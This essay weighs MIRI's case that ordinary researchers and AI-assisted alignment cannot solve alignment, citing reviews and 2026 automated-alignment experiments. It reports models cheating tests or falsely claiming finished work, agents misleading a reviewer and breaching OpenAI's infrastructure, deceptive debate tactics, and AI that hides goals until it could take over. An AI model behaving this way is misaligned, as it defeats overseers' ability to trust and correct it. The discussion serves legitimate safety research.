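| Change | Sound and convincing | Unsound but convincing | Chance that a convincing proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Researcher believes every sound proposal | 100 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Twice as many proposals are sound | 180 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Ten times as many proposals are sound | 900 | 1,800 | 33% |
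| Only 0.1% of unsound proposals convince | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

A field that produced ten times as many sound ideas would still be wrong about two thirds of the ideas it believed in, while a field no more inventive than today's but very hard to fool would be right about nine in ten. MIRI's argument is therefore mainly about *b*, the rate at which bad ideas convince good researchers, and much less about researchers' ability to invent good ones. Yudkowsky wants people who no longer expect an approach to work when it won't, which would make *b* very low.

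Even 90% might not be enough when a mistake kills everyone. To reach 99%, the researcher could believe in only about 1 in 11,000 unsound proposals.

Nobody knows the real rates. If half of all proposals were sound, the researcher who falls for 20% of bad ones would be right about 82% of the time. The example also leaves out testing, which can expose a bad idea that has convinced everybody.

### Whether intelligence makes people harder to fool

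MIRI says that people one or two steps beyond Einstein "might" notice when they are rationalising, but it offers little evidence for this apart from Einstein himself. His example shows that a sound theory can convince a brilliant person early. It is hard to know how often unsound theories also convince such people, because people tend to forget the unsound ones.

Even Einstein was confident in some wrong ideas. In 1913 he published an earlier version of his theory of gravity with the wrong equations, and he defended it for about two years. In 1936 he and a colleague concluded that gravitational waves do not exist, and a referee for a physics journal found the mistake. Isaac Newton, whom many people would rank with Einstein, spent decades on alchemy. If people of this ability could be so confident in bad ideas, making humans modestly smarter than them might not be enough to solve alignment.

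Intelligence surely helps people avoid some errors. A good mathematician finds a gap in a proof that a weaker one misses, and part of alignment research may consist of arguments people can check this way. But the errors that worry MIRI most come from wanting a theory to be true. Psychologists call this tendency myside bias and have generally found it only weakly linked to intelligence. A clever person can also invent better excuses for a failing idea. The studies compared people within the ordinary range of ability, so the link could be different far above it. Still, they suggest that the trait MIRI wants is partly separate from what IQ tests measure, so an enhancement programme aimed only at IQ might not produce enough of it.

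### Whether practice on weaker AI carries over

Most critics of this premise rely on testing. If researchers can practise on weaker AI and apply what they learn to stronger systems, they don't need to be nearly as good at judging ideas in advance.

In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Collier argued that if AI improves continuously, humanity will have more than one chance to solve alignment. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares were relying on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they have little in common with any that people have studied.

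An alignment researcher who shares most of the book's conclusions answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, comparing superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Space agencies already have spacecraft and relevant experience, but they get only one attempt to deflect it. The researcher considers work on today's AI similarly relevant but insufficient. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people learn something, but they still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. The researcher also points out that the book's disaster story doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because its AI can't improve itself much until after humans have lost control.

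The reply is right that gradual progress doesn't give anyone a second try at the fatal step. But a modified version of Collier's point still holds, since practice could make the one try easy. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, in the book's online supplement, compare relying on methods developed for weaker AI to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Contrary to MIRI's intent, the example illustrates how practice can help. NASA had to do nearly all its testing of the Viking 1 lander on Earth, and the lander reached the Martian surface safely in 1976, at the agency's first attempt. This was possible because engineers understood the relevant physics and could calculate how conditions on Mars would differ. The dispute is therefore partly about whether alignment researchers have a comparable theory. MIRI thinks they don't, and a list of successful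 tests would not be enough to show otherwise.

Kraus complains that MIRI gives no reason for a clean break between safe and dangerous AI. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be expecting a sudden jump in machine intelligence, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. *Contra Collier on IABIED* contains a reason that doesn't depend on such a jump, which partly answers Kraus's complaint. An AI that can't take over has nothing to gain from trying, so it may behave well whatever its goals are. Once it is capable enough to succeed, the same goals give it a reason to act differently, so a small rise in ability could cause a large change in behaviour.

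This is a real problem for testing, but it would arise only if the AI had a fairly accurate idea of its own strength. An AI that overestimated itself might try too early and get caught, which would give its developers the warning they needed. The researcher who wrote the reply also thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous superintelligence will closely resemble earlier models or be the first to scheme seriously.

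### Evidence from the models of 2025 and 2026

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, revisits Yudkowsky's 2022 list, including his warning that methods which work on less intelligent systems may stop working on highly intelligent ones. The post agrees that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released that year, was harder to align than the much older GPT-3. But it argues that developers didn't need one method that worked on both, because they only had to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to GPT-5.5. It adds that the sharp rise in capability Yudkowsky expected to cause trouble had not yet come, although AI companies were already using their models heavily in AI research.

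Commenters on the post were less reassured. One pointed to OpenAI's o3, which had a reputation for lying, and to models that flattered their users. Developers had improved on o3, but in this commenter's view newer models sometimes just had a different fault, such as cold argumentativeness instead of friendly flattery. The commenter found these failures acceptable for now, but worried that they undermined the claim that developers were coping with each step.

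Another commenter argued, based on Anthropic's own safety reports, that the company had less reason to be confident in the alignment of each new generation of its Claude models. Part of Anthropic's evidence that a model was not secretly pursuing bad goals was that it lacked the ability to hide them, and that evidence gets weaker as models improve. This objection is more serious than a list of embarrassing behaviours, because developers can train against flattery when users complain about it, but good concealment produces no complaints.

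A third commenter thought training could change more than appearances. Newer coding models were less likely than earlier ones to delete all of a program's tests so that none failed. This is evidence that developers can correct a visible fault over several generations of models, but it doesn't show whether the newer models care about working code or have only learned which tricks their developers punish. Another participant replied that no one knew what was inside the models.

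Some experiments have tested carry-over more directly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a weak AI model trained a stronger one, standing in for humans supervising something more intelligent than themselves. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 100% if it did as well as it would have with perfect supervision. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 23% with small, publicly available models. Copies of Claude then continued for five days and reached almost 100%.

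The most successful method did not carry over well to a larger model. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary by an outside writer, it scored 97% on the small models. When Anthropic applied it to a full-size Claude Sonnet model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. This is a strong example for MIRI of a result that looks like a solution and isn't one. But the failure did almost no harm, and the researchers discovered it by running the method on a larger model, which is the kind of practice Collier and Kraus have in mind. One method's failure on one larger model is also weak evidence about the methods that companies have used successfully for several generations.

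In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger study in which AI agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and obedience to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic chose these failures partly because researchers can measure progress on them with stand-in tests. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the full paper, which has the same title as the earlier experiment, warns that its finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. Where a good test exists, it catches most of the bad ideas that would otherwise convince people. MIRI's argument is about problems that lack such a test, particularly how an AI will behave once it is able to defeat humanity.

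*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* disputes MIRI's view that the field has made very little progress. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares still reason as they did when they expected a rather sudden intelligence explosion and imagined an AI's values as a single mathematical function to maximise. The tests of 2026 give some support to both sides. Researchers have clearly become better at fixing faults they can see, but nobody has shown that the same methods would work on faults an AI could hide.

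### How confident anyone can be that practice will not be enough

*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by an alignment researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, identifies a gap in their reasoning. The reviewer accepts something like the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in today's world, would kill everyone. But developers may not build it for decades. By then they may have had powerful AI for years, and they will probably be much more used to seeing their systems do harmful things nobody intended. The book's conclusion also requires that none of this change the outcome. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares give almost no support for that claim, and expects many chances to reduce the risk before superintelligence is built.

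Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had criticised the book, made the same objection to Rob Bensinger of MIRI. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he accepted that MIRI calls present work insufficient, not irrelevant. He then asked how anyone could be so sure that it is insufficient, even counting work that researchers might do with help from AI close to human level, or in extra time they gained by keeping such AI under control. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10%. He is willing to call the situation crazy and wants the option of slowing AI down, but he doesn't think a global halt is the only measure that would make a difference.

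Someone else in the same discussion asked the opposite question, which was why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. It is fair to ask this of a company that wants to build a superintelligence. If the chance of failure were even 10%, most people would want much better evidence before letting the company go ahead. But the question doesn't establish that researchers can't succeed, and MIRI needs that claim to argue that extra time alone wouldn't be enough. Ordinary researchers could still finish the work in 30 years even if it isn't safe enough to rely on today.

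Commenting on *The Problem*, MIRI's main statement of its views, one critic imagined three years of work on AI close to human level before anything was obviously superintelligent, and guessed that this practice would make a takeover about three times less likely. Applied to MIRI's own estimate of above 90%, that reduction would leave a risk of roughly 30%, which is still terrible but no longer a near certainty. Similarly, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that a takeover is plausible but argues that a probability above 98% does not stand up to scrutiny.

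Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is that MIRI has framed its view so that no possible evidence could count against it. They have a stake in the matter, since they published the essay on the website of Mechanize and write that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Still, if MIRI treats bad behaviour in weak AI as proof of the danger but gives good behaviour no weight, experiments can only support its view. That view would be easier to test if MIRI named some result short of superintelligence that would change its mind. An example might be a theory that correctly predicted, over several generations of models, which training methods would stop working and when.

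### Reviewers and institutions

Scientists already check each other's judgement. Journals use referees, laboratories repeat each other's experiments, and rivals have good reason to look for mistakes. If overconfidence is the main problem, an organisation might correct for it without changing anyone's brain.

Suppose, using the invented numbers from earlier, that five ordinary researchers study every proposal separately. Each accepts 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, and a proposal passes only if all five accept it. If their mistakes are independent, about 59 of the 100 sound proposals pass, but only about 3 of the 9,900 unsound ones, so a proposal that passes is sound about 95% of the time. The five researchers' joint approval would be more reliable than the approval of the single exceptional researcher who accepts 0.1% of unsound proposals.

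Real researchers' mistakes are correlated, because they read the same papers, learn from the same teachers and often want the same result. If just 5% of unsound proposals fell into a blind spot that all the reviewers shared, 495 of them would get past all five, and only about 11% of the proposals that passed would be sound. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly help.

The case for enhancement is strongest if all present humans share the worst blind spots. If those blind spots belong to particular schools or professions, the case is weakest, and reviewers who want a proposal to fail might be a better remedy than people with higher IQs. An organisation could hire reviewers with different training, pay them to find mistakes and leave the final decision to someone with no share in the profits. AI companies in a race have little reason to do this, but it would be much easier under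 a halt, and MIRI has not shown that it would be useless.

### Benson-Tilsen's philosophical problems

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is more sceptical about better methods and organisations. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he reviews several ways of supporting human thought without changing the brain, including devices such as the printing press and the search engine, habits of mind such as mathematical proof and noticing one's own rationalisations, and ways of working together, such as a good research group. He thinks they all face the same difficulty, that people can't see or understand their own thinking. A programmer can copy another programmer's code and find and fix its faults, but nobody can do the same with another person's train of thought. Methods that work for one group therefore often fail in another. People also keep their blind spots longest in tasks where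 they get little feedback.

Benson-Tilsen's main reason for wanting enhancement differs from MIRI's. He thinks that getting safely through the creation of AI with the full range of human abilities will probably require solving philosophical problems that people now alive can't solve in the time available, which he puts at some decades. His claim is about finding answers, whereas MIRI's is mostly about recognising them. If he is right, hardly any of the proposals in the worked example would be sound, and even a researcher who couldn't be fooled would reject them all and have nothing to build. He wants many people with ability 7 SD above average because he thinks only they could produce the missing ideas.

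He does not list the problems in this passage, so readers have to take much of the claim on trust. Philosophers have failed to agree about consciousness, knowledge and ethics after centuries of work, but engineers often manage without settled foundations, and an AI that stayed obedient and correctable might not need a finished theory of ethics. His argument also depends on the time limit. If a halt could last for a century or two, present humans and their descendants might solve problems that they could not solve in a few decades. MIRI's argument about false confidence would still apply after 200 years, because the people deciding when the work was finished would be no harder to fool than people are today.

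### MIRI's own record

Critics can reasonably say that MIRI's failed research from 2017 to 2020 is weak evidence about other researchers. Most of today's researchers experiment on large models, so they could succeed or fail for quite different reasons. The episode is better evidence about judgement, since it is one more case of intelligent people backing an unsound idea. But MIRI's researchers noticed this themselves within about four years and said so in public. They did so without building a dangerous AI and without being enhanced, so people of ordinary scientific ability can sometimes tell that they don't have a solution.

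*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* claimed that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who disagreed with him and had predicted the course of AI rather precisely. One commenter said this was mainly true of Paul Christiano, and that even he had made mistakes, apparently including a lost bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had also lowered his probability that AI would transform the economy gradually, by his own definition of gradual, to 40%. Another commenter replied that several other people had shared Christiano's views, and that trusting Yudkowsky's writing would have led to bad predictions. These exchanges suggest that Christiano forecast somewhat better than Yudkowsky, but they also support MIRI's general point, since even the best forecasters have found AI hard to predict.

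That point also applies to Yudkowsky, who has rejected nearly every alignment proposal he has seen. In the worked example, where 99 proposals in 100 are unsound, someone who rejected them all unread would be right 99% of the time. His rejections may be correct and well argued, but they aren't good evidence that he would recognise a sound proposal. He could provide better evidence by picking out ideas that later succeed in a difficult field where people can check the answer and survive if he is wrong.

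## Why they reject leaving alignment research to AI

AI-assisted alignment is the plan of having AI systems do much or all of the research needed to align stronger AI systems. MIRI understands the appeal, since AI researchers who doubt that people can solve alignment would naturally turn to AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more practical reason for the plan. Once AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, human safety researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up, and only other AI systems could work at the same pace.

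### Superalignment and the plans of 2026

OpenAI announced the best-known version of the plan in July 2023 and called it superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the problem within four years. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, run it on a very large scale and use it to align a superintelligence.

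The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic after publicly complaining that safety had come second to products. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of MIRI's online resources for If Anyone Builds It, attributes the collapse to researchers' concerns about negligence at OpenAI and adds that Anthropic now seems to treat the same idea as central to its strategy. The team's end is poor evidence about whether the plan would work, because the team broke up over the company's conduct and did not yet have an automated researcher to test.

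OpenAI still has the same aim. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, it said that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that such a system could also do safety or alignment research. It admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that same weekend for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

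Geoffrey Irving has worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he thinks the leading laboratories plan to train a model to have a good character, use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems as they get stronger (an approach called scalable oversight), and watch closely for bad behaviour to stamp it out. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will.

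Irving is also a co-author of the clearest description of how the research would pass from people to machines, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, wrote at the UK institute:

1. Developers build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that the agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own.
2. They use each generation of agents to gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and leave more of the research to the agents each time.
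3. They hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform humans at every relevant task.

In the later stages, humans would act like a funding body, deciding where the money goes and reading the reports.

### An AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous

MIRI's first objection is that an AI capable of solving alignment would itself be dangerous. On the If Anyone Builds It website, MIRI argues that the direct solutions people discuss require understanding much more about intelligence and how to build it. Scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. An AI that could solve alignment would have to understand minds far better than the best scientists do, and MIRI expects such an AI to be capable of strategy and deception. It could also use the same knowledge to build a superintelligence that served its own goals.

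This argument wouldn't apply to every difficult problem, since a program as narrow as Stockfish threatens nobody. MIRI's objection therefore depends on the claim that no similarly narrow system can do alignment research.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from humans could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, developers would probably have an AI that could do useful alignment research for at least some time before humans lost control.

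Carlsmith and MIRI could both be right, because they are talking about different levels of AI ability. An AI might first match the best human researchers, later become able to overpower humanity, and only after that become able to solve all of alignment unaided. Developers could use it safely after it matches the experts and before it can take over. Carlsmith and MIRI disagree about how much work developers could get done in that interval, which Carlsmith's argument allows to be very short.

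### Training rewards what persuades the graders

MIRI says that developers have no "ground truth", or independent source of right answers, with which to train an AI specifically for alignment research. They can train a chess program by letting it play, because the rules determine who won. But they have no comparable test of whether an alignment method works, because researchers can't learn from a fatal failure.

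Developers could ask human experts to grade the AI's research instead. Bowkis and colleagues explain how this could go wrong, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, on tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If graders reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the mistakes they notice.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that something similar happens in the board game Go. If developers train a program against a single opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that exploit that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger player. An automated researcher might likewise get better at satisfying its graders while its alignment research got worse.

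Current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own documents, reporting that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise the cheating because they knew that no solution existed, but an alignment researcher given a convincing answer by an AI would not have that advantage.

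Experts could also judge every piece of research correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from all of it together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 50% chance of secretly working against its developers, and that ten research papers each halve the odds of this. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and the papers are worthless. The risk is then about 5%, and more papers built on the same assumption can't bring it below that. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to make this problem worse, since copies of one model share their training and tend to make the same mistakes.

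### Humans could not check the answers

MIRI's secondary argument, which may be the harder one to answer, is that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right, or distinguish an honest proposal from a trap. Researchers already misjudge one another's ideas, even though they have years to think and no colleague is trying to fool them.

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, finding a flaw in an AI's plan doesn't help developers much. They can keep rejecting plans until they get one too complicated for them to fault, but this doesn't remove the real flaws. In the earlier invented example, a researcher believed 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones. Suppose an AI rewrites every rejected proposal without changing the idea behind it, and each version has the same chance of convincing the researcher. After ten versions, the researcher has accepted nearly all of the sound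 proposals and 89% of the unsound ones. Only about 1% of the accepted proposals are sound, compared with 4% when the researcher saw one version of each, which is hardly better than accepting everything unread.

A real reviewer would probably become suspicious long before the tenth version, so this is close to a worst case. But it shows that an AI can weaken a check just by producing more attempts than any human author would.

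Irving described an experiment on the related problem of long, confusing arguments. It tested debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides who is right. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, had humans debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

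Irving thinks the same problem could affect any method of scalable oversight once AI systems are too strong for humans to supervise reliably, and he knows of no good solution. The problem is better evidence for MIRI's case than a thought experiment, because people actually won debates this way. But Barnes and her colleagues found and fixed several other flaws in the rules of debate before getting stuck on this one, so methods of checking can improve.

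MIRI also doubts that companies would act on a warning if they got one. It imagines a young AI that regularly tells its developers it will betray them when it is more capable. The developers blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying so, which comes close to training it to deceive them. The problem in this story is careless companies rather than the limits of human intelligence, so regulators could in principle fix it without enhancing anyone.

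### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

These objections form a dilemma. An AI weaker than the best human researchers can write code and run experiments, but it won't supply the understanding those researchers lack. An AI much stronger than the researchers might supply it, but it might also deceive them, and they would have no way to find out.

The dilemma arises only if the AI is dangerous and its alignment proposals are hard to check. If people could reliably check a proposal, they could use it even if they didn't trust the AI. If they could trust the AI, they could accept a proposal they didn't understand, as patients do with a surgeon. But to trust a very capable AI, they would first have to know that it was aligned, which is the problem they wanted it to solve.

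MIRI's critics therefore look for a kind of AI, or a kind of work, that falls in between.

### Checking and inventing

People can often recognise an answer that they couldn't have found. Many mathematicians, for example, can follow a proof they would never have thought of. If alignment is similar, AI systems could produce the ideas and humans could do the easier job of judging them.

Carlsmith points out that anyone who expects humans to solve alignment without AI already assumes that humans can recognise a solution. This is a good reply to people who want a halt only to give ordinary researchers more time. It is a weak reply to MIRI, which doubts that ordinary researchers would recognise a solution even if they wrote it themselves.

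Carlsmith also accepts that an AI's work is harder to judge than a colleague's. He distinguishes between examining a piece of work and examining the process that produced it. In his example, a detective believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary person could hardly have made it up. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence. Researchers likewise rely on knowing that their colleagues are mostly trying to get things right, and they may not know this about an AI.

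They could try to learn it by studying the AI. For example, they could train the AI on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. They could also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI could deliberately behave well in these tests. The method is therefore most useful for an AI with no hidden aims, and developers would have to establish separately that their AI had none.

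Some kinds of research are also easier to check than others. Carlsmith thinks checking is easiest when success can be measured with a number, such as a lower rate of flattery. He is also fairly optimistic about ordinary science, because experiments and mathematics have helped scientists reach agreement. He is much less confident about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people judge claims mainly by thinking and arguing. Alignment involves a good deal of conceptual research, including new theories of how intelligent agents work and overall arguments that a system is safe.

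MIRI's claim that nobody can check AI-written alignment research is therefore too broad, since researchers can check whether a method reduces flattery in today's models. The claim is far more plausible for conceptual work, and Carlsmith himself assumes that the path to a safe superintelligence requires some. The philosophical problems that lead Benson-Tilsen to want enhanced researchers would also count as conceptual work.

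### Adding up small, checkable tasks

Carlsmith thinks developers could first automate experimental alignment research, where results are easier to judge than in conceptual work. They could then use an enormous number of automated experiments to find better ways of checking the conceptual work.

He suggests several experiments of this kind. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then use the model to try to reproduce the results, and the published work would show whether they had succeeded. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helped people find mistakes they had previously missed. They could also run a simulated society and test which checking methods led people to the right forecasts about it.

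These ideas are valuable because they let people test MIRI's pessimism about checking. MIRI's claim that humans have no way to check an AI's proposal would be much weaker if non-experts with AI help reliably reached the right answers in fields they didn't understand, and stronger if they repeatedly failed.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why dividing the research into small tasks might not be enough. Even a simple-looking task, such as searching a model for bad behaviour, involves many decisions about what to look for and how to interpret it. Somebody also has to judge how much a test on today's models reveals about a stronger one, and combine the evidence, including the parts that depend on one another. Dividing the work doesn't remove these judgements, but it still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is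 true in alignment.

Carlsmith's experiments have a similar limit. The physicists can check their answer because somebody else already knows it, but nobody knows the answer for superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues still see some hope. They propose their own experiments with known answers and think progress on them would make automated alignment more trustworthy.

### One generation aligning the next

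The plan would also be easier if AI never had to make a large leap. Carlsmith's first goal is an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Following Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He reasons that building such an AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so humans who could do the latter could also build the AI researcher and then finish faster with its help. Even if they couldn't align a superintelligence directly, they might still manage to build the researcher and get the rest of the way with it.

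This partly avoids the dilemma's circularity, because developers would need to trust only an AI of roughly human ability, which would then help them align a slightly stronger one. Carlsmith adds that humans could keep supervising the work even after the AI surpassed them.

But each handover could introduce a mistake. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next one correctly, the chance of ten handovers without a mistake is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. A later generation might find and fix an earlier mistake, which would raise the chance that the final AI is aligned, unless the mistake had produced an AI that tried to hide it.

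Irving worries that one of these handovers will differ from the rest, because people can supervise the training of models below human level, but models beyond that level increasingly have to supervise themselves. None of the laboratories' evidence comes from models in that position. He remarked that a perfectly aligned superintelligence could probably supervise the training of its weaker predecessors without trouble, but developers have to train the weaker models first.

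Irving has disagreed with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, about this since they worked together at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would continue to behave well as it became more capable. Irving is less confident of this, partly because of his work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. His team had trained it fairly successfully not to say racist things when it answered factual questions. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

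Sparrow was far weaker than the models of 2026, and Irving allows that better models may apply what they have learned more sensibly in new situations. He also helps run Resolution, a new nonprofit that looks for methods the laboratories neglect, so he has some interest in finding the laboratories' methods inadequate. But his conclusion is milder than MIRI's. He thinks a model that started close enough to good behaviour might correct itself and stay good as it grew stronger, or might go badly wrong, and that nobody yet understands the process well enough to predict which.

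### What the experiments of 2026 measured

MIRI made its objections before AI agents could do much research. By the second half of 2026 there was some direct evidence, and its relevance to those objections depends mainly on whether the agents' tasks had measurable answers.

The most impressive results come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the August study of ten measurable alignment failures. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their scores. They were not allowed to copy good answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general ability.

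The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

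They also tried something close to having one generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet's best method brought that version to 65% on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the plan of small steps, but Sonnet had a score to improve at every stage, and humans could still recognise the bad behaviour of models at this level.

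Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. The 2.4% figure counts only the cheating they caught, and they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

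*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research that had no score to improve. It used the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built to handle. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer each question, plus further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

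They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement about what the experiments meant. They began with ambitious ideas similar to the human authors', dropped them after small and inadequate tests, and wrote up the negative results as findings. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

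Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and their mid-2026 result may soon be out of date.

Their experiment also bears on whether checking research is easier than inventing it. AI reviewers identified many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. This may mean AI can already judge research better than it can do it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of reconsidering their approach.

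OpenAI reports on much more work, all of it the company's own. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using about three working days of agent time for every day of human work. Agents succeeded more often between January and July, but OpenAI measured this only on tasks whose outcome it could establish. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

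| Study | Was there a measurable answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, scores on tests of ten known failures | Agents reduced all ten and beat one-shot human ideas on seven |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No, the original authors judged the papers | Agents did the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers |
| OpenAI | Yes, for the tasks included in its success rates | Success rose, but longer tasks often needed human help |

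The successes weaken any suggestion that AI too weak to be dangerous is useless for alignment, but they barely affect MIRI's main objection, which is about work that nobody can reliably test. Chen and colleagues themselves point out that agents can't make progress on a failure nobody knows how to measure.

The rejected papers fit MIRI's view somewhat better, since the agents did worst where training has no clear answer to reward. But the agents may have had too little relevant training, and Irving expects models to improve at such work within a few years as companies collect better training data. The human experts also easily saw that the papers were bad, whereas MIRI predicts research that convinces experts but is wrong in a way that matters. An experiment could test that prediction by asking experts to judge convincing AI-written research whose conclusions only the organisers could verify,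 including some from models instructed to mislead the experts.

An AI also doesn't need to be a brilliant researcher to cause trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then paused part of its training for two weeks. These agents were nowhere near able to overpower humanity, so they did not yet present the dilemma MIRI describes. But the incident makes it harder to assume that AI will become useful for alignment well before it becomes difficult to contain.

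### Handing the problem to something smarter

Some readers of Yudkowsky's "back off and augment" comment thought his plan was much like OpenAI's. In both, people who can't solve alignment create someone or something smarter and hope that it can. MIRI accepts the comparison and describes enhancement as a more realistic way of handing the whole problem to a smarter entity.

MIRI's answer is that humans come "pre-aligned". A biotechnologist who makes a person more intelligent only has to avoid damaging the human motives that person already has, whereas an AI developer has to create good motives, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how. Carlsmith, who favours AI-assisted alignment, agrees that enhanced people might have human-like values by default. He supports careful work on enhancement and sees it as an alternative if neither humans nor expert-level AI can solve the problem, but he thinks it would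 be unwise to count on it.

This answer addresses whether enhanced researchers can be trusted, but not how others would check their work. If one of them announced a solution that nobody else could follow, ordinary people would be no better at finding a mistake in it than if an AI had written it, and would have to rely on the researcher's honesty and judgement. MIRI's preference for enhanced humans over AI therefore depends on how safe it is to assume that greater intelligence would leave human motives intact.

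## Why they trust enhanced humans more than AI

MIRI calls humans "pre-aligned" because the human brain already produces affection, guilt, pity and a wish for other people's approval. Those feelings often fail to make people behave well, but no engineer has to work out how to create them.

### What enhanced humans would share with everyone else

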